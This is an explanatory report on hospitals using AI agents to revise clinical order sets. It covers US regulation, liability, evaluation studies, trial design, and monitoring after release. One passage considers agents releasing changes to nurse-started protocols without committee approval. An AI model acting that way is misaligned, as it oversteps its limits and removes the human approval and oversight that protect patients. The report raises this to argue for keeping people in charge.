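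PSQH's *ISMP Develops Guidelines for Standard Order Sets* points out that staff also need to know what to do when they find an order set that breaks the rules. For example, a nurse who finds a wrong dose at night should have a number to call.

### What Medicare requires

American hospitals that treat Medicare patients have to meet federal conditions, and one of them covers order sets. Under section 482.24 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a hospital may use order sets, standing orders and protocols only if it meets four requirements:

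- The medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leadership have reviewed and approved them.
- The hospital can show that they agree with nationally recognized, evidence-based guidelines.
- The same groups review them regularly for usefulness and safety.
- A practitioner responsible for the patient promptly dates, times and authenticates the orders in the patient's record.

Section 482.23 of the Code of Federal Regulations makes permission to give drugs from an order set depend on these requirements.

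Federal inspectors read the rule more narrowly than its text, which seems to cover every order set. If an order set is only a menu from which a doctor creates orders for a patient, they don't count it as a standing order, and the four requirements don't apply. Those requirements do apply to anything a nurse may start before a doctor has ordered it for that patient. An order set can contain both, so if a menu includes a protocol that lets nurses replace potassium when a patient's level is low, the hospital must approve and review that protocol under the rule.

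This reading was still in force in 2026. *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, revised many of the inspectors' instructions but did not list the one on order sets among the changes.

Most of a knee-replacement order set, including its pre-ticked lines, is probably a menu, because nothing happens until the surgeon signs. Medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders should still approve changes to it, because the regulation explicitly names order sets and a wrong default does the same harm whether or not it counts as part of a menu. Software should also flag any suggestion that would let a nurse act before the surgeon signs, since a small change of wording can bring an order under the rule.

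For orders that fall under the rule, inspectors accept a yearly review. A hospital that follows ISMP's two-year limit may therefore need to review nurse-started protocols more often than the rest. It must also have a way to update them promptly when national guidelines change. Agents are a good fit for making these updates.

The hospital's quality staff may prepare the regular review, as long as the medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders read it and act on it where needed. Agents could presumably prepare it too, but the leaders would still have to read the result. If an agent on its own released a change to a nurse-started protocol, the hospital would not have the approval the rule requires.

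### Does the FDA regulate a tool for committees?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies that exclusion. This final guidance replaced a 2022 version in January.

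The exclusion covers software that analyzes medical information, such as clinical studies and guidelines, and gives recommendations to health professionals. The professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently. The software must not be intended as their main basis for a decision "regarding an individual patient", according to the law quoted in McDermott's *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance*.

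A tool that helps a committee revise a template doesn't clearly fit this language, because the committee isn't making decisions about an individual patient. FDA guidance says the term "decision support" can include order sets for specific conditions, and the law firm Hooper Lundy lists tailored order sets for clinicians among the agency's examples of software that is not a device. But both describe order sets, which the committee approves, rather than the software agents that propose changes to them.

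The FDA would probably not regulate such a tool as a device if the tool reads guidelines and order sets, shows its sources and leaves the decision to professionals. This is an inference from the wording of the law, so a hospital buying a tool should ask the vendor to state its regulatory position in writing.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains that under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same overall approach.

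Several drugs can prevent clots after a knee replacement, so a tool that proposed only apixaban might not qualify for this leniency if the FDA applied the guidance to it. Listing the reasonable alternatives would be safer and would also help reviewers.

The argument that the tool is not a device is weaker if agents can release changes by themselves, because no professional would then review the evidence first. The prescriber would see a filled-in dose, but probably not the guideline or reasoning behind it.

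### Transparency rules and the European Union

A separate federal rule requires suppliers of certified EHRs to disclose how their predictive tools work. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* explains that these disclosures, called "model cards", should let hospitals see how developers built, trained and validated a tool.

The federal office for health information technology (ASTP/ONC) has proposed removing the requirement entirely in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The comment period closed in February 2026, and the change was still a proposal in August. Drummond Group advises developers to keep their current disclosures until a rule is final.

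The model card requirement currently applies only to tools supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). A hospital that builds its own agents, or buys them from a separate company, may not get a model card, so it should write what it needs into the contract. This includes the model's name and version, the sources it searches, test results on order sets, and notice before any of these change.

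In the European Union, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating individual patients. A tool that only revises templates may fall outside that definition, but one that drafts a patient's orders probably would not. The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Makers of such systems will have to design them for human oversight, including helping users stay aware of automation bias, but these duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

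### Who answers for harm

In *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, Prictor (2022) works through an invented case under Australian law. A hospital patient recovering from a heart attack already takes a drug that acts as both an alpha-blocker and a beta-blocker. The decision-support software was designed on the mistaken assumption that its list of beta-blockers includes such drugs. It therefore finds no beta-blocker among the patient's medicines and recommends one. The clinician prescribes it, and the patient dies at home three days later from the combined effect of the two drugs.

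Prictor concludes that a court would probably find the clinician negligent, even though the software was wrong. The court would ask how likely such an error was, how serious the harm could be, and how hard it would have been to check the patient's medication record. The clinician could argue that respected colleagues also rely on such software, but few of them would likely testify that relying on it completely is competent practice. Prictor observes that clinicians must therefore guard against the system that is supposed to help them.

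When an order set contains a wrong default, the prescriber still signs the order and is the person best placed to notice that the patient has, for example, failing kidneys. But a resident can't reasonably recheck the evidence for every line of a 35-page order set at each use. The prescriber is therefore more clearly responsible for a problem visible in the patient's chart than for a default that is wrong for everyone.

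The hospital bears more responsibility in the second situation because it chose the default and told its clinicians to use it. Prictor does not analyze hospitals' liability. In the United States, a hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and, in many states, for its own. Approving a dangerous template without a proper review could count as the hospital's own negligence, depending on the state and the facts.

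The vendor is usually the hardest party to hold liable. A patient suing a software company for negligence in Australia would first have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, which is already established between doctor and patient. A vendor of order-set agents could also argue that the hospital's experts reviewed and approved the change. Practice Fusion did have to pay over its opioid alert, but that case involved payments from a drug company rather than an honest mistake.

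A new EU directive on product liability will give European patients another route to compensation. It explicitly treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by defects, without requiring proof of negligence. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026.

Contracts can also shift the cost of errors in a vendor's content between the vendor and the hospital, so the hospital should look for clauses that hold it responsible. It should keep a record of each approved change, including the evidence the reviewers saw, their names and their reasons. If an approved default later harms someone, this record may show that the hospital took reasonable care.

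The same records can count against the hospital. Suppose the agents flag an excessive blood-thinner dose in March, the warning goes unread among thousands of other suggestions, and a patient bleeds in October. The patient's lawyer could show that the hospital had received a specific warning seven months earlier. A hospital should therefore have someone read warnings about dangerous drugs within days.

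## Testing before and during clinical use

A committee can approve a change that has no effect or does harm, so a hospital has to test whether the agents find real problems and whether the revised order sets improve care. The first five tests below mostly evaluate the agents and the people who check their work. Only a controlled comparison can show how a revised order set affects prescribing and patients.

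| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated records | Whether the agents can use the EHR's functions and build valid orders | How they cope with incomplete data and busy staff |
| Past cases with known answers | How often the agents reach the answer people reached | Problems that nobody noticed at the time |
| Planted errors | What share of known errors the agents find | Whether real errors are as easy to find |
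| Silent running | How well the agents do on current data | Whether people would use their output well |
| Limited use | How much time reviewers save, and how they respond | Rare harms |
| Controlled comparison | Whether a change altered prescribing or outcomes | Whether another hospital would see the same result |

### An agent in a test EHR

A simulation lets an agent place orders without risk to patients. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most thorough so far, in which an agent called MIRA had free use of a test EHR with no connection to a working hospital. MIRA questioned another language model, which played a patient and answered from a real patient's recorded history. MIRA could then order blood tests and scans, prescribe drugs, request operations and admit the patient, choosing from more than 85,000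 options. The test results came from the real patient's record.

The researchers tested MIRA on 574 past emergency cases from a Boston hospital, each with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. MIRA's diagnosis matched the recorded one in 88.9% of them. Four board-certified physicians worked through 311 of the cases in the same system with the same information. They were right in 78.1% of those cases, and MIRA was right in 87.8%. A second group of six physicians, four of them residents, scored 71.1%.

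MIRA's prescriptions are more relevant to order sets than its diagnoses. A physician checked 468 prescriptions it wrote for 56 patients and judged the dose correct in 97.6% and the route (such as by mouth or into a vein) correct in 97%, which leaves 11 wrong doses and 15 wrong routes. A clinician reading one patient's draft might catch such an error, but in a template it would recur every time someone used the order. The physician also found no severe drug interactions and no doses unsuited to a patient's kidney function, but with 56 patients the true rate of either problem could still be as high as about 5%.

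These results probably make MIRA look better than it is. The physicians had to type questions to a chatbot in unfamiliar software instead of seeing and examining the patient as they normally would. The researchers also excluded cases that lacked essential information and patients whose admission diagnosis differed from the final one. The cases come from a widely used research database, so some of them may have been in the underlying model's training data. Ferber and colleagues think this is unlikely but accept that their figures may be an upper limit.

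Scores can also depend on how the simulation works. In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 play a doctor diagnosing simulated patients. It was right in 52% of cases when GPT-4 also played the patient, and in 46% when a model called Mixtral did. Cutting the number of questions and tests it could request from 20 to 10 lowered its accuracy to 25%. The models are old, but newer simulations also have settings that could affect scores. Accuracy on written exam questions only weakly predicted accuracy in these consultations, so a vendor's exam score is poor evidence that an agent can do a hospital's work.

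Simulation is best for checking the mechanics of an order set. An analyst can extend the usual test order to a range of invented patients, including one with failing kidneys and one already taking warfarin. An invented 77-year-old would have exposed the gap in Houston's drugs for itching. Software also restricted MIRA's laboratory and imaging requests to valid codes, so MIRA could not order a test that didn't exist. A hospital could similarly restrict its drafting agent to the hospital's own list of orders.

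### Old order sets and planted errors

A hospital can test its agents on old order sets that it later corrected. City of Hope, for example, could give the agents its carboplatin orders from before the nausea guidance changed, along with the new guidance. The agents should then move the affected treatments into the highest risk group and suggest olanzapine.

A hospital can test the agents on past corrections to its order sets, but the model may have learned the newer recommendations in training. Success would then show little about how it would handle future ones. The hospital should therefore favor corrections made after the model's training data ended. Past corrections also include only errors that someone noticed, so agents could do well on them and still miss the errors that nobody has noticed.

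Planting errors avoids this problem because the hospital chooses which errors to hide. Vanderbilt's planted errors were all missing or unrelated drugs. A harder test would add wrong doses, wrong durations, wrongly ticked boxes and recommendations that were standard a few years ago. It would also include some unaltered order sets, to count false alarms, and use only sets that nobody had consulted while writing the instructions.

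As in tests of reviewers, a small number of planted errors gives only a rough result. If only 10 of them involve blood thinners, a system that misses a quarter of such errors could still find all 10. If a hospital cares most about blood thinners, most of the errors it plants should involve them.

The hospital should also run ordinary software on the same order sets, and credit the agents only with what they find beyond it.

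### Silent running at Mass General Brigham

Mass General Brigham's adverse-event agent has been through most of these stages, and its developers have published the results and an account of the work. The system reads notes about cancer patients on immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumors but can also make it attack healthy organs. Several specialized agents look for six such reactions, grade their severity and judge whether the doctor attributed them to the drug. The hospital's testing method can also be used for agents that revise order sets, but the accuracy results don't carry over because this system does a different task.

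In *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice*, Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues (2025) describe building an answer key as the first step. Two people labeled each past note, and an oncologist settled their disagreements. This took about six months. Without reliable labels, the team could not have told the model's mistakes from the labelers'.

The team also set its pass marks in advance. The system had to reach an F1 score of at least 0.75 and a precision (the share of reported reactions that were real) of at least 0.80. The median alert had to arrive within two days, and reviewers had to overrule fewer than 10% of the system's labels. On past notes, the final version had a precision of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.84, so for every 100 real reactions, it would find about 84, miss 16 and add four or five false alarms.

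Research coordinators then tried the system on old notes for a research registry, where a mistake could not affect anyone's care. For the next three months, the team ran the system silently, checking its output but not sharing it with clinicians outside the project.

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system performed worse on 884 new notes from May to July 2025 than on older notes. On the new notes, the F1 score combining whether a reaction was present, whether the drug had caused it and how certain the doctor was came to 0.72 for current reactions and 0.79 for past ones. On the older notes, the separate scores for these judgments had all been 0.91 or higher. The researchers attribute the drop to new note templates, different wording and a wider range of patients. Tests on past data had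 overstated how well the system would do.

The field guide reports an F1 score of 0.91, much higher than the journal article's 0.72, for what appears to be the same 12-week live period. The field guide's score counts the detection of any reaction, while the article's combines several judgments, which may explain the difference. Only the field guide's score passes the team's threshold of 0.75. A hospital should therefore fix both the formula and the pass mark for each measure in advance.

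Similarly, the field guide reports that reviewers disagreed with only 2% of labels, yet the journal article reports that the severity grades fully matched a person's on just 62% of notes. Both can be true. Each note has 12 severity labels (six reactions, current and past), and if 4% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, about 39% of notes will contain at least one:

- 1 − 0.96¹² = **0.39**

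The effect is worse for order sets, which are longer. On the same assumption, an agent that gets 99% of lines right would make at least one mistake in 63% of 100-line order sets.

The team estimated that work on the model and its instructions took less than 20% of the effort. The rest went into connecting data, validating results, justifying the cost, planning for changes in performance, and governance. The team avoided some of this work by dropping its plan to analyze notes in real time. The registry had 96 hours to enroll a patient, so a daily run was enough. A live connection is even less necessary for order-set agents, which could work from a periodic export of the order sets.

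To create a hospital's own answer key, two pharmacists independently labeling 100 order sets would need 400 hours in total at City of Hope's rate of two hours per review. Settling their disagreements would take additional time.

### What silent running means for order sets

Silent running of order-set agents doesn't require a stream of patients. For three to six months, the agents could review the current order sets each time a guideline or the formulary changes, while the clinical owners and the committee revise order sets as usual without seeing the results. At the end, a pharmacist who took no part in those revisions would compare the two lists of changes. Changes that only the committee made may be ones the agents missed, and changes that only the agents proposed are either useful additions or false alarms.

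Someone still has to read the agents' output as it arrives. If the agents report a dangerous dose in the second week, the hospital can't leave it in place for the sake of the test. A pharmacist should confirm the problem, have it corrected, and record that the agents found it first.

A hospital can also test a proposed default on last year's patient records without changing the order set. Suppose the agents propose ticking apixaban by default in the knee-replacement set. An analyst can count how many of last year's knee-replacement patients would have needed it unticked because they already took another blood thinner or had failing kidneys. This gives the number of patients the default would have put at risk, but not how many of them clinicians would have protected by unticking it.

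### Limited use

The next step is to let a few reviewers use the suggestions, perhaps one or two disease teams working on lower-risk order sets. Even this stage benefits from a comparison group, to measure how long the work takes without the agents. In a preliminary study at Mass General Brigham, two coordinators using the agents took an average of 161 seconds per note. The researchers estimated that the same work would take 600 seconds unaided, and the resulting speedup of about 3.7 times depends on that estimate.

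In a later randomized study, 17 research staff each labeled 20 past notes, some with the agents' help and some without. The median time fell from 428 seconds without help to 242 with it, making the staff about 1.8 times faster. The two studies used different staff and notes, but an estimated baseline can easily exaggerate the benefit.

The agents' help also made the staff more consistent. On one group of notes, their agreement score rose from 0.22 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy improved much less. The share of notes on which a person got all six current severity grades right rose from 19.4% to 25.9%. People may have agreed more because they were all accepting the same suggestions, including the wrong ones. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and did not design the study to rule it out. A hospital whose pharmacists suddenly agree more about order sets shouldn't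 assume that they have become more accurate.

For order sets, a similar study would have pharmacists review some sets with the agents and others without, in random order, and compare how many known errors they found per hour with and without them. This would also settle whether using the agents is better than spending the same time reading the order set, a question the Vanderbilt study left open.

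### A language-model assistant in Kenyan clinics

The strongest evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and are not physicians, see most of the patients. Penda added an assistant based on GPT-4o to its EHR, where it reads the clinical officer's notes and comments on the diagnosis and treatment. The assistant is a single model advising on one patient at a time, not a team of agents, and it does not revise order sets.

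In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 in which a clinical officer had consulted the assistant. They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records, or 7.8% (95% confidence interval 6.5% to 9.3%), and considered 37 of these a major concern. The most common problem was an unsuitable drug. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had been harmed as a result.

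The same reviewers judged that the advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of records. Advice can therefore get a favorable overall rating even when a meaningful share of it is harmful, and a hospital should ask its reviewers about harm separately.

Harmful advice also seemed more persuasive than good advice. It appeared at least partly in the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). Among records whose initial notes already contained a safety problem, the assistant's advice led to a full or partial fix in only 22%. The comparison may overstate the difference, because in many of the major cases the assistant had failed to object to something the clinical officer had already written. The officer could "adopt" that advice without doing anything, whereas correcting a mistake took work.

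A review of records can't show whether patients would have done better without the assistant, so the group also ran a randomized trial of a newer version. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it between April and July 2025. The analysis covered 9,347 patients. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with the same unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed a higher level of care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

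Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the unassisted group. After adjustment for differences among clinics and clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the assistant's favor, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were spread so unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 585 patients to the unassisted group and 90 to the assisted group. A trial of order sets could reduce this imbalance by matching similar sites before randomizing them, as the opioid trial in the Bronx did.

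The assistant improved the notes. Reviewers had about 70% higher odds of finding an appropriate diagnosis in the assisted group, and the same was true for an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failures did not detectably fall. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller reduction.

### What to measure after a change

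The Kenyan results show how much a conclusion can depend on what is measured. The main options for evaluating a change to an order set are below, from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' ratings | Share of suggestions that reviewers consider useful | It is an opinion formed before anyone has used the change |
| Acceptance | Share of suggestions the hospital adopts, or of users who leave a new default alone | People accept bad changes too |
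| Orders placed | Share of eligible patients who get the intended order, from any source | The intended order may be wrong for some of them |
| Errors | Wrong or missing orders per 1,000 eligible patients | The count depends on how hard someone looks |
| Patient outcomes | Clots, bleeding, readmissions and deaths within a fixed period | They are rare, and much besides the order affects them |

Measuring the effect of a change to an order set requires counting orders placed outside the set too. Suppose that before apixaban was added to the knee-replacement set, surgeons ordered it separately for 210 patients a year. Afterward, they order it 200 times a year from the set and 10 times separately. Counting only orders from the set would show a rise from 0 to 200, even though the same number of patients get the drug. The only benefit is that surgeons save some time.

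Pharmacists' corrections are a convenient but unreliable way to count errors in a test, because pharmacists who know about the new default may check it more carefully. It's better to have someone review a random sample of patients from both groups without knowing which version of the order set each patient's clinician used. The reviewer should grade how serious each error is, so that a dangerous dose counts for more than an unnecessary blood test.

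Outcomes should include the harm a change might cause as well as the harm it is meant to prevent. Giving blood thinners to more patients will probably reduce clots and increase bleeding, so a trial that counted only clots would favor whichever version prescribed more.

Not every change needs the strongest measure. If an order set stops repeating a blood test that nobody uses, counting the tests is probably enough. If good trials have already shown that a drug helps a certain group of patients, a hospital can reasonably check only that those patients get it at the right dose. A new default dose for a blood thinner needs at least a count of errors and bleeding events.

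### Comparing the old version with the new

The fairest comparison is a cluster randomized trial that runs the old and new versions over the same period. Randomizing individual patients would work badly, because a clinician who had just seen the new default might remember it when treating a patient assigned to the old one. Randomizing clinicians is possible, but those who share a clinic talk to each other. In a study in Kenya, a configuration error briefly gave some clinical officers in the unassisted group access to the assistant. A hospital should check which version clinicians at each site see, on the first day and regularly afterward.

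If every site will eventually get the new version, the hospital can stagger the release and choose the order at random. With 24 clinics in three groups of eight, the schedule might look like this.

| | January–February | March–April | May–June | July–August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Old | New | New | New |
| Group B | Old | Old | New | New |
| Group C | Old | Old | Old | New |

In March and April, the hospital can compare group A's results under the new version with B's and C's under the old one. If clinicians everywhere are becoming more cautious about a drug, that will show up in all three groups. The hospital can also stop before group B switches if patients in group A are bleeding more. But the new version's results come disproportionately from later months, so the analysis has to allow for changes over time. Simply comparing all the "old" results with all the "new" ones has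 the same weakness as a before-and-after study.

Hospitals can also randomize by order set instead of by clinic or ward. A hospital with one orthopedic ward can't randomize its knee-replacement set across sites, but it may have approved changes to 60 different order sets. It could release a random 30 of them now and the rest in six months, then compare the two groups' errors per 1,000 uses. This would test the agents' suggestions as a whole instead of any single change. The hospital should release corrections to dangerous errors immediately and exclude them from the experiment.

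### How many clinics a trial needs

Prescriptions from the same clinic tend to be alike because the same clinicians write them and share habits. A 200th prescription from one clinic therefore adds less information than one from a new clinic. The within-clinic correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 when two prescriptions from the same clinic are no more alike than two from different clinics, and 1 when they are identical.

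If each clinic contributes *m* prescriptions and the correlation is *ρ*, the sample has to grow by this factor:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Suppose a trial would need 1,000 prescriptions in each arm if they were all independent. Each clinic supplies 200, and the correlation is 0.02.

- Growth factor: 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98
- Prescriptions per arm: 1,000 × 4.98 = 4,980
- Clinics per arm: 4,980 ÷ 200 = 24.9, or **25**

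The whole trial would need 50 clinics and about 10,000 prescriptions, enough to detect a rise in correct orders from 50% to a little over 56% with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level.

Collecting data for longer barely reduces the number of clinics the trial needs. With 2,000 prescriptions from each clinic instead of 200, it would still need 21 clinics per arm, and even more data per clinic would not bring that below 20. Using more clinics would require far fewer prescriptions overall. With 50 prescriptions from each clinic, 40 clinics per arm would be enough, for a total of 2,000 prescriptions per arm.

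The number of clinics needed depends heavily on the correlation, and 0.02 is only an assumption. In planning their trial, Agweyu and colleagues allowed for a growth factor of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinical officer, which implies a correlation of about 0.006. The example above would need 11 clinics per arm at that value and 55 at 0.05. A hospital can estimate the correlation from its own past prescriptions before choosing the trial's size. A staggered release needs a different calculation that also accounts for the number of steps.

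Rare outcomes require much larger trials. To detect a fall in bleeding from 2% to 1%, a trial would need about 2,300 independent patients per arm. With 200 patients per clinic and a within-clinic correlation of 0.02, it would need about 11,500 patients in 58 clinics per arm. Deaths and hospital admissions were so uncommon in the Kenyan clinics that detecting a modest difference would have taken more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations the researchers cite. Most hospitals would therefore need to be part of a large system to run a convincing trial of errors or orders on their own, and would have to join with others to study serious harm.

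### Has anyone tested agents' changes on patients?

There appears to be no published trial of whether order-set changes proposed by agents improve patients' outcomes. Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, reviewed 43 studies of health-care agents, from a search up to December 7, 2025. Most tested agents in simulations or laboratories, and few measured safety or patients' outcomes. The Vanderbilt system is among the 43, but its evaluation covered only suggestions and ratings. The review would have missed any trial published in 2026.

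Two studies come close to testing this approach in patients. Evans's study put appendicitis order sets that drew partly on ChatGPT into use and reported patient results, but it had no separate comparison group. The Kenyan trial was randomized and measured patient outcomes, but it did not involve order sets or a team of agents.

To find out what the agents add, the first trial would need three groups of clinics. One would keep its old order sets, another would use order sets that the agents helped to revise, and the third would use order sets that pharmacists had revised without agents in the same number of hours. Without the third group, an improvement would show that revising order sets is worthwhile, but pharmacists might have achieved the same improvement alone.

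## Releasing, monitoring and reversing a change

Agents can speed up drafting an order-set change, but they probably can't shorten the wait for its release by much. Changes took a median of five months in the children's hospitals trial, which involved no agents, and the trial gives some idea why.

### Where the five months go

*Facilitation as an effective strategy to reduce excessive antibiotic prophylaxis* reports a trial in nine American hospitals, where surgeons often gave children antibiotics for longer after operations than guidelines recommend. Each hospital had a stewardship team to reduce unnecessary antibiotic use, with at least an infectious-disease physician and a pharmacist. In November 2020, the researchers went through the guidelines with all nine teams and asked them to change their order sets to match.

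The researchers then trained the teams at staggered times in random order, a design called a stepped wedge. Three hospitals were trained in May 2021, three in November 2021 and three in May 2022. The training was four two-hour online sessions on facilitation, which means helping colleagues change how they work, for example by presenting evidence well and handling conflict. Every two months, they asked each team about its order sets.

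The teams completed 66 of the 87 changes they attempted, each taking between one and 20 months. The trial did not measure how much of this time went on persuasion, building or committee meetings, but the teams' comments are mostly about surgeons. One clinician said that success "depended on strong relationships with surgical specialties." *Dissemination of a facilitation strategy to de-implement unnecessary post-operative antibiotics* (Tetteh, Obeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual obstacles: surgeons doubt the evidence, worry about infections, prescribe out of habit and may barely know the stewardship team.

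The software can also cause delays. In *From “Local Control” to “Dependency”*, a study of health systems that moved to a single vendor's EHR, one leader describes "months and months of testing with all areas."

| When the team worked on the change | Completed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely before the training | 8 | Median 2 months |
| Started before and finished after | 25 | Mean 8 months |
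| Entirely after the training | 33 | Median 3 months |

These counts exaggerate the effect of training, because the hospitals spent about twice as long in the trial after the training as before. At their earlier pace, they would have started and finished about 16 changes afterward instead of the actual 33. The training may explain the rest, but so may the teams' growing experience.

There is no sign that training made individual changes faster. Only quick changes could finish before the training, so any slow ones from that period ended up in the middle row of the table. This could explain most of the eight-month average.

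*Reducing Inappropriate Post-Operative Antibiotics in Pediatrics* (Newland, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports patient outcomes from the same trial. Children received antibiotics for more than 24 hours after 11% of operations before the training and 10% after it. For spine surgery, which four hospitals targeted, the share fell from 33% to 26%. Both declines were statistically significant after adjustment for time and hospital, and infection rates did not change significantly. The comparison measures the effect of adding training to order-set changes, so it does not show the effect of the order-set changes alone.

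Agents could help persuade departments by preparing figures on each one's own prescribing, which one team member found the most useful thing to share with surgeons. Someone the surgeons trust would still have to present the figures. Eight hours of training is short compared with months of delay, and the follow-up study has cut the training to three hours.

### Releasing the change

According to *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, hospitals typically update AI devices by logging the change, testing it, checking that it works locally, releasing it in stages and monitoring it closely. They decide beforehand what would make them reverse it. The same sequence suits order sets. Once the committee has approved the new apixaban line in a knee-replacement set, the sequence might go as follows.

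1. An analyst builds the line in a test copy of the EHR, and software lists every field that differs from the current version.
2. A second analyst places test orders and checks every alert, dose limit and value list that involves apixaban. A value list tells the software which codes belong to a group, such as blood thinners.
3. The hospital names an owner, with a deputy, who will watch the results and can reverse the change without waiting for a committee.
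4. The analyst saves the old version with its dates of use and practices restoring it in the test copy.
5. The people who use the order set receive a short notice of what will change, why, and whom to call about problems.
6. One or two units get the new version first, for perhaps two weeks. If the hospital has only one orthopedic ward, it can start with a few surgeons.
7. The analyst repeats the main tests in the live EHR, using an invented patient whose orders can't reach the pharmacy, before and after the wider release.

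The last step is useful because a change can break on its way into the live EHR. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) lists moving content between computing environments as a recurring cause of malfunctions, along with software upgrades and updated codes.

Nurses and pharmacists need notice of a change as much as surgeons do. If the revised order set starts apixaban 12 hours after surgery, a night nurse who expects the first dose in the morning might think the order is a mistake. A correction to a dangerous dose should go to every unit at once.

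### Faults that nobody notices

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. All four involved alerts and reminders rather than order sets, and none involved AI agents.

| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed, but the alert still used the old one | Over 3 years | 9,774 alerts missing |
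| Lead tests for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions about sex and smoking, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| Reminders of all kinds | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Aspirin and similar drugs for heart disease | A drug-classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

One patient can trigger the same alert many times, so the number of patients affected was much smaller than this. The researchers estimated the numbers by using the periods when the software worked to predict how many alerts should have appeared each day.

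Doctors quickly reported the extra alerts, some of which recommended a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. The missing alerts went unnoticed for much longer because a doctor who sees no alert has no reason to suspect a fault. The amiodarone fault was especially hard to spot because patients already taking the drug kept its old code, so the alerts dwindled over several years instead of stopping at once. A researcher found it by chance in 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration.

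Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Eighteen named EHR upgrades as a cause, and 18 named changes to codes or data fields. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users' reports, nine from testing, and only six from reviews of performance data. None was totally confident that their hospital would catch every fault before it reached users. The respondents volunteered through a professional mailing list, so the survey can't show how common malfunctions are across hospitals.

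A list can become wrong without anyone editing it. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which software mishandled the way a drug enters the body. One hospital had an alert for smokers who were not taking anything to help them quit. The alert's list of treatments included varenicline in any form. When a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came on the market, the software automatically added it to the list, and smokers who used the spray no longer triggered the alert. One of the researchers noticed the problem after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

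In another case, several organizations had alerts recommending beta-blockers for certain heart patients. The alerts did not fire for patients who used timolol eye drops for glaucoma, because timolol is also a beta-blocker.

The case closest to the knee-replacement example involved blood thinners. One organization had set its duplicate-drug alerts to ignore drugs given by different routes, which makes sense for an antifungal shampoo and an antifungal tablet. But doctors also got no warning when a patient on a blood-thinner tablet was prescribed an injected one. A hospital with this setting could add apixaban tablets to an order set that already lists enoxaparin injections, test both lines successfully, and still have no protection against a patient getting both.

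Comments that clinicians typed when overriding an alert, such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", revealed three of the nine faults, so the hospital should have someone read these comments. It should also search for value lists that contain both a whole-body and a local form of the same drug, because Wright and colleagues found that such lists are often wrong. Software should report any new form of a drug that an alert or list already uses.

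None of this would reliably reveal an alert that has stopped working. For each important alert, the hospital can keep a record for an invented patient who should trigger it and have software test the alert on that record every night. If the alert doesn't appear, the software notifies the alert's owner the next morning.

### What to watch after release

Problems can return long after a successful launch. Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, counted potentially harmful errors that the design or use of new electronic prescribing software had helped to cause at an Australian children's hospital. The rate was 1.49 per 100 orders in the first ten weeks, 0.87 after one year and 1.11 after four years. The four-year rate was not significantly different from the initial one. A hospital that stopped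 checking after the first year would have missed the later increase.

For a changed order set, four measures cover most of what can go wrong.

| Measure | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| How often clinicians change the default | The default is wrong, or the patients have changed | It suits patients better, or clinicians have stopped checking it |
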